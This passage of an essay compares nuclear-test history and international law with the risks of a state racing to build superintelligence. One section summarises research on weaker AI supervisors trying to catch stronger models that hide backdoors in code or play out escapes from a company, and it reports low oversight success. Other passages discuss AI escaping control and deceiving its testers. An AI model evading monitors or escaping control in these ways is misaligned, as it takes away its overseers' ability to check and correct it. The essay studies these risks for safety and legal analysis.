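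The government could not ask the public to consent to the danger without revealing the bomb, so it was reasonable not to hold a debate in wartime. But secrecy does not excuse its failure to tell the president, or to ask a separate group of cleared physicists to look for mistakes. If Bethe is right, even Compton had not read the calculations.

Whether the scientists wronged that farmer depends partly on what they believed. In the roulette case, the friend who pulls the trigger thinks there may be a bullet in the chamber. Someone who pulls it after checking that the gun is empty has done something much less serious. Bethe thought he had similarly ruled out igniting the atmosphere. Compton, on Buck's account, thought the chance was about three in a million and went ahead.

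Public criticism eventually led to a better check. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in March 1946, Bethe called concern about chain reactions in air and water "very well taken" and then explained that no such danger existed. But the government kept the fuller report by Konopinski and his colleagues secret until 1973. In 1975, the radiation physicist H. C. Dudley revived the fear in an alarmed article. Dudley was wrong, but an official asked the Livermore weapons laboratory to respond, and its scientists reworked the problem with modern computers.

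### A "Compton constant" for AI

In May 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who campaigns for AI safety, called on AI companies to make a calculation like the one before Trinity. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reports that he wanted them to work out the "Compton constant", the probability that humans lose control of a superintelligent AI. He put it at 90%. He hoped that a figure agreed on by several companies would create the political will for global safety rules.

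Tegmark and three of his students had just published a method. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied whether a weaker AI can supervise a stronger one. Many developers hope to control superintelligence with a chain of such supervision, in which a trusted AI checks a slightly more capable one, which then checks the next. The team called the supervisor the Guard and the AI trying to get past it Houdini, and had language models play four games:

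- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the one secret killer among them.
- In Debate, a judge hears two AIs argue for opposite answers to a question.
- In Backdoor Code, Houdini hides a flaw in a computer program and the Guard inspects it.
- In Wargames, Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company while the Guard tries to stop it.

They scored the players with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. A Guard rated G beats a Houdini rated H with probability

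p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Equal players each win half the time, and a Guard rated 400 points below Houdini wins about one game in eleven. The team measured how skill in each role rose with a model's general ability, then used the results to predict how well a chain would work. Every link has to hold, so the probabilities multiply, and a chain of three links that each hold 90% of the time holds about 73% of the time.

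For a final AI 400 points above the first Guard in general ability, the best chain succeeded 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. A judge who guessed in Debate would be right half the time, so that result is less encouraging than it looks. Success rates were lower still against stronger AIs.

Tegmark's 90% is close to the failure rates in Backdoor Code and Wargames. But the paper itself gives no value for the Compton constant, and Engels and colleagues say that an estimate would require more realistic tests. (They call the Compton story apocryphal and quote yet another version of his odds, 3 in 100,000.) Their Houdinis were playing assigned roles, and an AI's skill at describing an escape may be a poor guide to its skill at escaping. The paper also treats the links as independent, though a mistake at one stage could carry over to the next.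 *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case, as of October 2026, of a leading AI company using this kind of supervision in production.

The paper's most useful point for a government may be that risk accumulates with repetition. If each new system carries the same chance p of a permanent loss of control, the chance of still being in control after n systems is (1 − p)^n. At 10% per system, it drops below half by the seventh. At three in a million, falling below half would take more than 230,000 systems. A state that persuades itself to take one gamble because the odds are fairly good may have to take it again the next year to stay ahead.

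### Why physicists could set a limit

The Livermore scientists had measurements of how nitrogen nuclei react, which their predecessors lacked. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975) reports that they assumed reaction rates far above the measured ones and simulated a bomb with the force of 375 million tons of TNT. The reactions in the air died out after adding less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy. They also considered the sea and found that even an ocean of pure heavy water, in which deuterium replaces ordinary hydrogen, would not keep burning. Batzel added that stars contain nitrogen at high temperatures, and that none has shown an unusual tendency to burn it over billions of years.

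The physicists knew which process might ignite the atmosphere. They could replace each unknown with a very pessimistic guess and still find that the reaction would lose more energy than it produced. Nitrogen also behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it, and something similar to the test had already happened in nature.

AI developers have nothing like this. Nobody has a complete list of the ways a superintelligence might escape, or has found a law that makes escape attempts fail. Häggström argues that no finite set of tests can cover all the situations an AI will meet once people are using it. He adds that testing an AI capable of deceiving its testers is circular, because they must already trust it to believe the results. Pessimistic assumptions don't help either. Konopinski and his colleagues exaggerated every danger and still got a reassuring answer, but anyone who assumes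 the worst about a superintelligence will conclude that it escapes.

That leaves expert judgement, and the estimates are too far apart to settle the question. Engels and colleagues report that, of two prominent AI researchers, Yann LeCun thinks the probability of losing control of AI is negligible, while Geoffrey Hinton thinks it is high enough that losing control is the default outcome.

AI developers have one advantage over the scientists at Trinity. They can build more capable systems in stages and study each one before going further, whereas the scientists could not first set off a much smaller atomic explosion to see how the air reacted. A state that races gives up much of this advantage, because it has less time to study each system before it builds the next.

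## American nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands, 1946–1958

A year after Trinity, the United States began testing nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands, a group of low coral atolls in the central Pacific. Makhijani (2025), in *The Legacy of U.S. Nuclear Testing in the Marshall Islands*, counts 67 tests by 1958, 44 at Enewetak atoll and 23 at Bikini. Their combined force equaled 108.5 million tons of TNT, or about 7,000 Hiroshima bombs. Radioactive fallout was a real danger, unlike the ignition of the atmosphere that had worried Compton, and it reached people who were neither American nor at war with America.

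The United States captured the Marshall Islands from Japan in 1944 but did not own them. From 1947 it governed them as a trust territory under United Nations supervision. Weisgall (1980), a lawyer for the people of Bikini, points out that the trusteeship agreement obliged the United States to protect the islanders' health and protect them against the loss of their land.

By then the Bikinians had left. In February 1946 the American military governor asked them to give up their atoll for the good of mankind and to end all wars, and they agreed. It is hard to call this consent, because they were answering the armed forces that governed them, they expected to go home soon, and they were asked a month after President Truman had approved the test plans. More than thirty years later, most of them were still living on a small island 400 miles away. Some had moved back in the early 1970s, after President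 Johnson declared Bikini safe, but had to leave again in 1978.

### The Bravo explosion

On 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb code-named Bravo on a reef at Bikini. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, had ruled out a fire in the atmosphere nine years earlier, but it underestimated Bravo's yield. The designers expected about 6 megatons and got 15, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). The official details of the mistake are secret, but the usual explanation is that the designers had treated one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel as almost inert, when in fact it broke apart in the explosion and fed the reaction.

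The fireball sucked up about ten million tons of pulverized coral, which fell back as radioactive ash. A large test in 1952 had dropped little fallout nearby, so the planners thought they did not need to evacuate the neighbouring atolls. The Arms Control Association's *No Promised Land* (2014) notes that nobody warned the people there either. The ash fell on Rongelap, 110 miles away, and on Utirik, farther east. American ships evacuated 236 islanders, but only two days later. They also evacuated 28 American servicemen from another island.

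A Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, was 14 miles outside the official danger area. Ash fell on it for hours, thick enough for the crew to leave footprints on the deck, and all 23 men became ill. The radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. American officials blamed a liver disease caused by blood transfusions, while Japanese pathologists blamed radiation. In a 1960s study, AALCO, a body that advises Asian and African governments on international law, replied that he would not have needed the treatment without the test.

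The danger area had covered 57,000 square miles, and its purpose was to keep foreign observers away rather than to protect anyone's health. After Bravo the navy enlarged it to 570,000 square miles. (The lawyers who later argued about it used a figure of 400,000.)

The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, announced that the evacuated islanders had no burns and were well. *Experiment in Annihilation* (Laurents, 1954) set statements like this one beside the news reports that contradicted them. (Laurents was a pseudonym of Harold Shapiro, whose son Max Tegmark later proposed the "Compton constant".) The commission took almost a year to disclose how far the danger had spread. The Federation of American Scientists' *Fall-Out* (1955) quotes the commission's estimate that about 7,000 square miles had been so contaminated that survival might have depended on prompt evacuation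 or shelter.

### The islanders' petition

On 20 April 1954, eleven leaders of the Marshallese Congress and a hundred other islanders petitioned the United Nations. They were careful to say they did not reject American rule, which they called by far the most agreeable they could remember. But people on two atolls were losing their hair and suffering from burns, and more and more islanders were losing their homes. *Petition from the Marshallese People* (US Mission to the United Nations, 1954) calls land "the very life of the people".

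The Marshallese petitioners asked first for the tests to stop at once. If that was impossible, they asked the Americans to move people and their belongings to safety before each explosion, teach them about the dangers, set aside money for lost property, and train local medical workers. The people of Rongelap had drunk water with radioactive dust in it because nobody had told them not to.

The islanders attached a condition to this second list. They would accept further tests only if the whole world's welfare depended on them and no other site was available. This is a demanding version of the necessity test, because a benefit to American security alone would not satisfy it.

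The petition went to the Trusteeship Council, the UN body that oversaw trust territories. Press' *Marshall Island H-Bomb Tests* (1954) reports that New Zealand's delegate said the islands used for the tests were little more than sandspits and every exposed islander had recovered. The people of Rongelap could not go home for another three years. A US government study concluded in 2013 that the fallout had undoubtedly harmed their health.

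The Soviet Union proposed that the Trusteeship Council ask the United States to stop the tests. India proposed asking the International Court of Justice whether they were legal, and pausing them until the court gave its opinion. Gerig's *Trusteeship Council Action on the Marshallese Petition Concerning Nuclear Tests* records that the Council rejected both proposals and voted nine to three for a resolution from Belgium, Britain and France. Six of the nine, including the United States, governed trust territories themselves. Press' *U.N. Approves U.S. Tests* (1954) summarizes the resolution as a recommendation that the Americans continue if they considered it necessary for world peace and security, which let the government that wanted the tests decide whether they were necessary.

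The islanders petitioned again in March 1956, when they learned that more tests were coming. The US government replied in its *Draft Statement on Nuclear Tests in US Trust Territory* that President Eisenhower had personally decided there was "no practicable alternative". The Council approved those tests too.

### Margolis against McDougal

In 1955 Emanuel Margolis argued in the *Yale Law Journal* that the tests were illegal. He held that the only exceptions to the freedom of the seas were certain police powers that states had by long custom or had granted one another by treaty, and that neither kind allowed a country to warn ships away from 400,000 square miles of ocean. He also argued that the tests broke the UN Charter, the trusteeship agreement and rules against polluting international waters and air.

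Myres McDougal, a law professor at Yale, answered Margolis in a long article with Norbert Schlei and in a short editorial. McDougal (1955), in *The Hydrogen Bomb Tests and the International Law of the Sea*, first argues that freedom of the seas was never absolute. States had long claimed coastal waters, enforced customs rules beyond them and closed areas for naval exercises. When such claims conflicted with shipping or fishing, the question had always been whether the claims were reasonable. McDougal is more persuasive here, since Margolis's rule would have made ordinary naval exercises hard to defend. But McDougal conceded that the American claim had no close precedent and that the areas closed for exercises were smaller.

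He then had to explain who decides what is reasonable. In his account, other governments usually do. One state makes a claim, the others tolerate it or protest, and law develops from what they tolerate. The same officials make claims for their own state and judge the claims of others. This works fairly well for fishing limits and customs patrols, because most coastal states want such powers themselves and so have a reason to judge their neighbours fairly.

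Defending hydrogen bomb tests as something every state is free to do works badly, because few states in 1955 had any use for that freedom. Those that did were the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, which had just announced that it would build its own hydrogen bomb. Japan asked the Americans to move the tests as far away as possible or make the bombs smaller, but the tests stayed where they were. The Marshallese couldn't accept or reject the American claim as a state could, because the United States conducted their foreign relations. State A would have the same difficulty if it defended its AI race in this way, because Country C has no AI programme and gains nothing from a rule that permits racing.

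The International Court of Justice in The Hague could have given an opinion on the tests, but American officials worked to keep the case away from it. Meeker (1954), in *Reference of Legal Questions re Marshall Islands Nuclear Tests to ICJ*, advised his State Department colleagues that the American legal position was "not invincible" and that they should make every effort to keep it from the court. According to a later State Department position paper, *India's Proposed Move to Have the General Assembly Seek an Advisory Opinion*, the department could not predict the ruling, thought politics might influence it, and did not want to be caught defying it. Even if this distrust of the court was sincere, it is hard to accept that the tests were plainly reasonable when the lawyers defending them were unwilling to risk an outside opinion.

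McDougal argued mainly that the tests were preparation for self-defence. A state defending itself may sink a fleet or invade a country, and temporarily closing part of the ocean is much milder. He concluded that the United States could take this lesser step, because it faced a rival that might soon be able to destroy it and the world had no reliable system of arms control.

The comparison fails because a state may sink a fleet that is attacking it, but the fishermen and the islanders had attacked nobody. A state's right to take drastic action against an enemy does not entitle it to harm bystanders, even less severely. McDougal would need a separate argument that the harm to outsiders was small and unavoidable.

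### Was there no alternative?

The United States might have agreed with the Soviet Union to stop testing, or tested somewhere else, but McDougal treated the lack of alternatives as common knowledge.

India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing in April 1954. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, rejected the idea that month because they believed that the United States was ahead and that the Soviet Union could use a halt to catch up and then break it. Supporters of a halt answered that monitoring stations could detect large explosions from far away. Eisenhower and the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, both showed little enthusiasm for a ban in early 1955, so nobody found out whether one would have worked. The Joint Chiefs' fear had some basis, since the Soviet Union abruptly ended a pause in testing in 1961. But they were arguing for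 testing to keep a lead, which is a weaker justification than having no other way to survive.

The government had a better case on location. The State Department said that no other place under American jurisdiction was less dangerous, and for bombs of this size that was probably true if danger is measured by the number of people at risk. When officials considered reopening Enewetak in 1961, Secretary of State Dean Rusk warned in *Letter from Rusk to Seaborg* that Americans could be accused of sparing themselves by exposing "our Asian wards". He was sure the tests were lawful but admitted there was a "plausible argument" against their legality, and he asked for another site. The next year's Pacific tests took place near Christmas Island and Johnston Island instead.

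### What the trusteeship allowed

The State Department relied on Article 84 of the UN Charter and a matching article in the trusteeship agreement. Under both, the territory was to "play its part in the maintenance of international peace and security". The territory was also "strategic", which placed it under the Security Council, where the United States had a veto.

This reading had some support. The Security Council approved the agreement in April 1947, nine months after the United States had exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini in front of reporters and foreign observers. No member could have been surprised that the United States wanted the islands for military purposes. The agreement expressly allowed bases and fortifications.

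But the trusteeship agreement did not mention bomb tests, and it also contained the promises about land and health. A base can take some land and leave the rest habitable, whereas Bravo made whole atolls dangerous to live on. If the clause about peace and security permitted that, the promises protected the islanders only when the United States had no military use for their home. Margolis's argument about the trusteeship was stronger than his argument about the freedom of the seas.

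### The harm McDougal left out

McDougal judged the harm to others by how much the warning areas kept them from using the sea. He found the interference with shipping "practically nil" and with fishing slight.

The tests hurt Japanese fishermen. AALCO reports that the waters closed for the tests normally supplied a fifth of Japan's tuna catch. Inspectors condemned 356 tons of radioactive fish between March and November 1954. This was well under 1% of the catch, but people stopped buying fish, and prices and fishermen's earnings fell by half. In their longer article, McDougal and Schlei questioned whether a country had enough of a right to fish in the open ocean to claim damages for such losses.

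The editorial also omits fallout beyond the warning areas, although by the time it appeared, scientists had found radioactive rain in Japan and India, and the commission had published its figures for Bravo. This fallout came down over most of the world, so nobody could close off the areas where it landed. If McDougal had counted it, he would have had to compare the security of the United States and its allies with a risk to everyone's health.

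### Ten thousand deaths per megaton

A large nuclear explosion carries radioactive material into the stratosphere, where winds spread it around the world before it comes down in rain and snow. Strontium-90 gets into food and milk and settles in bones, while caesium-137 spreads through the whole body. Hydrogen bombs also release neutrons that turn nitrogen in the air into carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that all living things absorb. It takes more than 5,000 years for half of it to decay.

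Linus Pauling, an American chemist, told the public that every test would cause more cancers and more serious birth defects. In January 1958 he gave the United Nations an appeal, signed by more than 9,000 scientists, for a test ban. Edward Teller, who had first asked whether a bomb might ignite the air, thought the alarm over fallout was absurd. In *Our Nuclear Future*, published that year, he and Albert Latter compared the danger of worldwide fallout with being an ounce overweight or smoking one cigarette every two months. They thought such small doses might do no harm. Teller also wanted to keep testing to develop "clean" bombs, which would get less of their energy from fission and so produce less strontium and caesium.

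Andrei Sakharov, who had helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, showed in 1958 that even a so-called clean bomb releases neutrons that produce carbon-14. To estimate the number of victims, he first calculated how much carbon-14 a one-megaton explosion produces and what dose a person would receive from it. He then added up the doses of everyone who would live while it decayed, which he treated as about 8,000 years with 30 billion people alive at a time. Finally, he multiplied the total by the chance of death or serious hereditary disease per unit of dose. After including other radioactive substances, he estimated about 10,000 victims per megaton, or 500,000 for the roughly 50 megatons that countries had tested by then.

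The estimate depends heavily on the second and third steps. Nobody knows how many people will be alive in 5,000 years, or whether cancer will still kill them. Sakharov also assumed that every dose, however small, carries some risk, and that the risk is proportional to the dose. A UN scientific committee thought in 1962 that it was prudent to assume that any dose causes some genetic damage. Radiation agencies still assume that no dose is harmless when they set safety limits, though they cannot confirm this at such tiny doses.

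*Radioactive Heaven and Earth* (1991), by International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War and the research institute that Makhijani heads, estimates that all countries' atmospheric tests will eventually cause 2.4 million cancer deaths, 430,000 of them by 2000. The tests totalled around 500 megatons, so this is roughly 5,000 deaths per megaton, half of Sakharov's earlier figure. The estimate rests on the same no-threshold assumption as his, and more than four-fifths of the deaths it predicts fall after 2000. AALCO cites a much lower estimate of hundreds of extra cases, but it covers only leukaemia caused by one radioactive substance over two generations.

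### Deaths that nobody can trace

Teller and Sakharov could both have been right about the size of the risk. On Sakharov's assumptions, more than 3 trillion people would live during those 8,000 years, so his 500,000 victims imply an average risk of about one in seven million per person, well below the risks most people worry about. The total is large only because so many people bear the risk, as in the case of the poisoned river, but here the people exposed are all of humanity.

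A doctor could never identify the victims either. Suppose fallout gives each person in a city of one million a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying of cancer, and that one person in five would die of cancer anyway. The expected number of cancer deaths rises from 200,000 to 200,010. Chance alone would typically move the number by about 400 in either direction, so ten extra deaths would be undetectable. A doctor could correctly tell every family that lost someone to cancer that fallout was probably not the cause, even though it killed about ten people.

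Sakharov thought this made the tests worse. Those responsible would go unpunished because nobody could prove that they had caused any particular death, and future generations had no way to defend themselves. He also rejected the comparison with road deaths, arguing that cars improve people's lives and kill when someone is careless, and that the careless driver can be put on trial. Every test caused deaths from fallout, even when it went exactly to plan. His argument is close to the idea of fair exchange. A villager in India was exposed to the radiation but received no comparable benefit, unless one believes that American or Soviet bombs were keeping him safe.

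In 2010 scientists at the US National Cancer Institute estimated that fallout would account for about 55% of all cancers among the 82 people exposed on Rongelap and a neighbouring atoll. For the Marshall Islands as a whole, they estimated 1.6%, or about 170 extra cancers. A person from Rongelap with cancer could therefore say that the tests had probably caused it, but almost nobody else in the world could, even though nearly all the deaths in Sakharov's estimate would happen elsewhere.

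### The 1963 treaty

The Bravo test turned fallout into a worldwide political issue, and in Japan more than 30 million people signed petitions against hydrogen bombs. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in November 1958 while they negotiated. The Soviet Union resumed in August 1961 and the United States soon followed. AALCO reports an estimate that tests over the next two years released more radioactive material than all earlier explosions combined.

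In August 1963 the three countries signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allowed them to continue underground, where most of the radioactivity stays in the rock, and they did so for decades. France and China did not sign. (French tests in the Pacific later led to a case before the International Court of Justice.)

The 1963 test ban treaty weakens the claim that there was no alternative. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up the kind of testing that endangered everyone else, and neither lost its ability to deter the other. The same bargain may not have been available in 1954. The Americans first fully contained a nuclear explosion underground in 1957, in Nevada, and they could hardly have buried a 15-megaton bomb there. By 1963 they also had the results of the earlier tests. Still, the treaty shows that a state can sometimes keep most of its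 security while removing most of the risk to outsiders, though in this case the governments agreed to try only after years of protest.

### What the islanders received

The first payments went to Japan. The United States gave Kuboyama's widow the equivalent of $2,800, and in January 1955 it paid the Japanese government $2 million for losses from the tests. The Bikinians received compensation in 1956, ten years after they left home. The Marshallese exposed to Bravo's fallout received compensation only in the mid-1960s.

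A larger settlement came in 1986, when the Marshall Islands became self-governing in association with the United States. The United States provided a $150 million trust fund, which the new government accepted as full payment of all claims, past and future. A Nuclear Claims Tribunal then decided how much to award each claimant. Because no one could trace an individual's illness to the tests, the tribunal listed diseases and presumed that the tests had caused them in anyone who had lived in the islands at the time. This compensated some people whom fallout had never harmed, but requiring proof would have excluded nearly everyone who had been harmed.

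The tribunal awarded more than $90 million for illnesses and paid about three-quarters of it. It also awarded about $2.3 billion for damage to land on four atolls, including cleanup costs, but paid less than 1% of that before its money ran out. It closed in 2010. The United States has maintained that the 1986 settlement was final. Because the two governments had fixed the sum before anyone assessed the damage, the islanders, who had not chosen the risk, bore most of the cost of the damage beyond what was expected.

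## French nuclear tests before the International Court of Justice

France never signed the 1963 test ban treaty, and from 1966 it exploded nuclear weapons in the air over French Polynesia, mainly at Mururoa atoll. Some of the fallout reached Australia, about 6,000 kilometres away. On 9 May 1973 Australia and New Zealand each sued France at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states. American officials had kept their own tests away from the court, but the French cases gave its judges a chance to decide whether a state may expose other countries to radiation to defend itself.

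### What each side argued

The ICJ's *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* (1973), an interim order, lists three claims by Australia. The first was that every nation had a right to be free from atmospheric nuclear tests by anyone. The second was that dropping fallout on Australia without its consent violated its sovereignty, including its right to decide whether its people should be exposed to artificial radiation. The third was that France was infringing the freedom of the seas, which was also the subject of the 1955 debate over American tests.

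Australia's sovereignty claim did not depend on anyone falling ill. Australia objected that France had made a decision that was Australia's to make. This objection is close to Oberdiek's explanation of what is wrong with imposing a risk.

The Court can hear a case only if both states have accepted its authority. France sent no lawyers, but wrote that it plainly had not accepted. To show that it had, Australia relied on a 1928 treaty and a French declaration of 1966. France replied that the treaty had lapsed with the end of the League of Nations, and that its declaration excluded "disputes concerning activities connected with national defence". Australia doubted that developing nuclear weapons counted as defence, and added that the exception was invalid if France alone could decide what did.

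France had already answered the main complaint in a diplomatic note. Australia's own radiation advisers had reported from 1967 to 1972 that the fallout did not endanger Australians' health. France argued that there was no breach of law without proven damage, and asked Australia which rule set any legal limit on radioactive pollution. The question was fair, because states had not agreed on such a limit.

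### An order and a promise

In an interim order on 22 June 1973, the Court told France, by eight votes to six, to avoid tests that dropped fallout on Australia until the final judgment. The Court found that the scientific evidence did not rule out irreparable damage to Australia, but it did not find that the fallout was harmful. New Zealand obtained a similar order. France tested again that summer and the next. Australia recorded more fallout and accused France of "a clear and deliberate breach".

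In June 1974 the French president's office announced that France would soon be able to test underground. In July the president said that this round of atmospheric tests would be the last, and in October his defence minister confirmed it. On 20 December the ICJ (1974) held by nine votes to six that, because these statements legally bound France, Australia had got what it wanted and the court had nothing left to decide.

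The Court reasoned that a state's public promise can bind it if the state means it to, even if no other state accepts the promise. By this reasoning, if State A's president publicly promised never to switch on a superintelligence without outside testing, and meant the promise to be binding, Country C could hold A to it. But the Court said that judges should read such promises narrowly. An AI company's pledge would not bind its government.

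The judgment was hard on Australia, which had asked the Court to declare the tests unlawful. The majority treated that request as merely a means of stopping the tests. It relied partly on statements that French ministers made after the hearings, and did not invite Australia to comment, although Australia's attorney-general had said publicly that the French assurances fell short. Four dissenting judges wrote that Australia had a right to a ruling. Another dissenter, Judge de Castro, questioned whether France had meant to give up atmospheric tests even if its defence required them again.

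France kept its promise to stop atmospheric tests. When it resumed underground tests in 1995, New Zealand tried to reopen the case, but the Court refused because the 1974 judgment concerned only atmospheric tests.

### Is it wrong to drop harmless fallout on a neighbour?

De Castro asked whether sending radioactive material into another country is unlawful in itself or only if the material causes damage, a question the Court left open.

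Private law has examples of both rules. If you walk across my lawn without permission, you are trespassing even if you don't harm the grass. If smoke from your chimney drifts over my garden, I can usually sue only if it is bad enough. Australia wanted the Court to treat fallout like trespass, and France wanted it treated like smoke.

France's rule would make it almost impossible to stop a test, because nobody can trace a particular cancer to fallout. Australia's rule, taken literally, would give every country a veto over its neighbours' cars and power stations, since their exhaust crosses borders all the time. Fair exchange suggests a way out, since Australians also drove cars and burned coal but were not testing nuclear weapons. A stricter rule for fallout need not apply to exhaust. (Australia was a slightly awkward champion of this rule, because it had helped with atmospheric tests in the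 Pacific before 1963.)

An AI race fits neither rule well. Nothing from A's data centres has to enter C before a disaster, so C cannot complain of trespass. If the disaster comes, the damage will be obvious, but there may be no court left to hear C's claim. C would have to rely on a right to decide what dangers its people face, and the Court has never ruled on whether states have that right.

### The duty to prevent harm across borders

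C could also invoke an older rule, that a state must not let activities on its territory seriously damage another country. The classic case concerns a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, whose fumes damaged farms across the border in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held that no state may allow such damage if the case is of "serious consequence" and "clear and convincing evidence" establishes the injury. C would have only a forecast of harm as evidence, unlike the farmers, whose crops had already been damaged.

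The International Law Commission's *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) extends the rule to future harm. The Commission is a body of lawyers who write down and develop international law for the UN. Its articles cover activities that risk "significant" harm abroad, meaning harm that is more than detectable but need not be severe. Risk combines probability and severity, and includes "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm".

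Suppose C has 10 million people, and A's hurry adds a one-in-a-thousand chance that they all die. That adds 10,000 expected deaths in C, which would be hard to call insignificant even though the disaster will probably never happen.

A could reply that the articles cover only the "physical consequences" of an activity. The Commission gives the example of a weapons stockpile. The danger that it explodes is a physical consequence, but the danger that a government uses the weapons is not, because someone would first have to decide to use them. By the same reasoning, the articles would not cover the danger that A uses a superintelligence to dominate C. They might cover the danger that the AI escapes, since no government would have decided on that. But the Commission was thinking of explosions and chemical leaks, which follow from natural laws, and a court might hesitate to treat a computer program's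 choices the same way.

The articles also have limited legal force. Pemmaraju (2023), in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, recalls that the UN General Assembly "took note" of them, and governments have never turned them into a treaty. They bind A only where they match customary law, the rules that states follow because they consider them legally binding. The basic duty to prevent serious harm is customary law, but some of the detailed procedures may not be.

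### What A would have to do before switching it on

The duty is one of due diligence, so a state must take proper care but need not guarantee that nothing goes wrong. The more dangerous the activity, the more care the state must take, and it must keep up with new scientific knowledge. Failing to notice the danger would not excuse A, because the test is what a properly informed observer would have known. The burden of proof would also fall more on A, to show that it had been careful, than on C, to show that A had not.

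A also could not blame weak domestic laws. During the American Civil War, British shipyards built warships for the Confederacy, and the United States later claimed compensation. Britain argued that it owed only the care governments ordinarily take in their own affairs. The arbitrators objected that a government must change its laws if they are too weak to protect others. If a private company builds the AI, A must therefore regulate the company, require it to obtain permission, and stop it if it breaks the conditions of that permission.

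Suppose A's developers want to switch on a superintelligence in March. Under the 2001 articles, A must first assess the danger to other countries. If the danger is significant, it must notify them, send the technical information behind the assessment, and wait up to six months for a reply before authorizing the launch. If any country asks for consultations, A must discuss in good faith how to reduce the risk. It must also inform the people who might be harmed and find out their views.

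C has no veto. If the talks fail, A may go ahead, though it must still take C's interests into account. If A sends no notice, C can demand one if it documents reasonable grounds for its fear. Expert surveys and evidence of AI systems escaping control might be enough, but a vague worry is not. During the talks, C can ask A to reduce the risk and, where appropriate, to suspend the project for a reasonable period.

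A government in a race would strongly oppose these rules. If B is two years from superintelligence, six months is a quarter of the time A has left. A would also have to notify B, its rival, because B is one of the countries in danger. The articles allow A to withhold information vital to its national security, but it must still provide as much as it can, such as a general description of the risk and of how bad the harm could be. A could keep secret how its system works, but it would still have to disclose that the system might kill people in C.

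This is still much less than consent. But it would give C advance warning and a chance to find mistakes in A's reasoning, and nobody offered either to neutral countries before Trinity.

### Can A break the law if nothing goes wrong?

A duty to prevent a disaster is of little use if a state breaches it only when the disaster happens. In 2001 the Commission also finished a separate set of articles on state responsibility for breaches of any international obligation. Under Article 14, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event when the event occurs. If that applies here, A could risk everyone's lives without breaking the law, as long as no disaster happened.

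The procedural duties largely avoid this problem. In 2015 the ICJ held that Costa Rica had broken the law by building a road along its border with Nicaragua without first assessing the environmental effects, although Nicaragua had not proved significant harm. C could likewise complain that A had never made a proper assessment, without proving that anything would go wrong.

The Court may also be moving towards recognizing risk itself as a breach. Pavlopoulos (2026), in *The Obligation to Prevent Genocide*, reports that the Court now accepts that a state may breach its duty to prevent genocide when there is a serious risk of it. In 2007 the Court held that a state was responsible only if genocide took place. The duty comes from a treaty about one crime, so it does not settle what A owes C.

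*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) instead relies on human rights law, arguing that a state's duty to protect life covers threats from AI, even after humans have lost control of a system, and extends to people in other countries. The argument is plausible, but it would be hard to use against the countries most likely to race to develop AI. China has not ratified the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, and the United States denies that the treaty applies outside its territory.

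### The 2025 opinion on climate change

In July 2025 the Court gave its fullest account yet of the duty to prevent harm, in *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025). This is an advisory opinion, a non-binding answer to a legal question from a UN body. The General Assembly asked for it after a campaign by Vanuatu and other Pacific islands. Le Moli (2026), in *The Right to Health in the Age of Climate Accountability*, notes that the judges were unanimous and that in May 2026 the General Assembly called on all states to comply.

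The Court held that customary law requires states to take stringent care to protect the climate, even if they have not joined the climate treaties. The same reasoning could apply to AI, for which no comparable treaties exist. The Court also held that a state can be responsible for failing to regulate private companies. C would only have to show that A had carelessly supervised the company that built the AI, not that A controlled the company or the AI.

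The part on shared blame is the most useful to C. Every country emits greenhouse gases, so any country could say that its own contribution made little difference. Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* explains that the Court held a single state can still be responsible for its own breach. A therefore could not excuse its carelessness merely by saying that B was careless too.

But the judges could rely on decades of climate research, which governments had reviewed and largely accepted, and nothing comparable exists for superintelligence. Even if C persuaded a court that A had to take precautions, C might struggle to show which precautions would be enough.

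### The plea of necessity, clause by clause

If A had broken a duty to C, it could still plead necessity under Article 25 of the articles on state responsibility. This legal plea is similar to Walzer's supreme emergency. Article 25 rules out the plea unless A satisfies every condition in it.

A's act must protect an "essential interest". A's survival and independence surely qualify.

That interest must face a "grave and imminent peril". Domination by B would be grave, but it is less clear that it is imminent. In a 1997 case about dams on the Danube, the ICJ said that a distant peril can still count as imminent if it is certain and inevitable. A would therefore need to show that B was going to succeed and would use its success against A. A will have trouble insisting that its own forecast is certain if it also argues that C's fears are too speculative for a court.

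The act must also be the "only way" to protect the interest. According to the International Law Commission's commentary, the plea fails if another lawful course is available, even a more expensive or less convenient one, and this includes cooperation with other states. In the Danube case, Hungary had abandoned its part of the project because it feared environmental damage. The Court rejected its plea partly because, as the Commission recalls, Hungary had other means of dealing with a vague peril. A would likewise have to rule out every lawful alternative to racing.

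A probably fails the next condition, which is that the act must not "seriously impair" an essential interest of the states to which A owes the duty, or of the international community as a whole. Survival is an essential interest of C too, and humanity's survival is an essential interest of everyone. A cannot consistently argue that a small risk of killing people impairs their interests only if it comes true, because A treats the danger it faces as a present emergency even though that danger is also only a risk.

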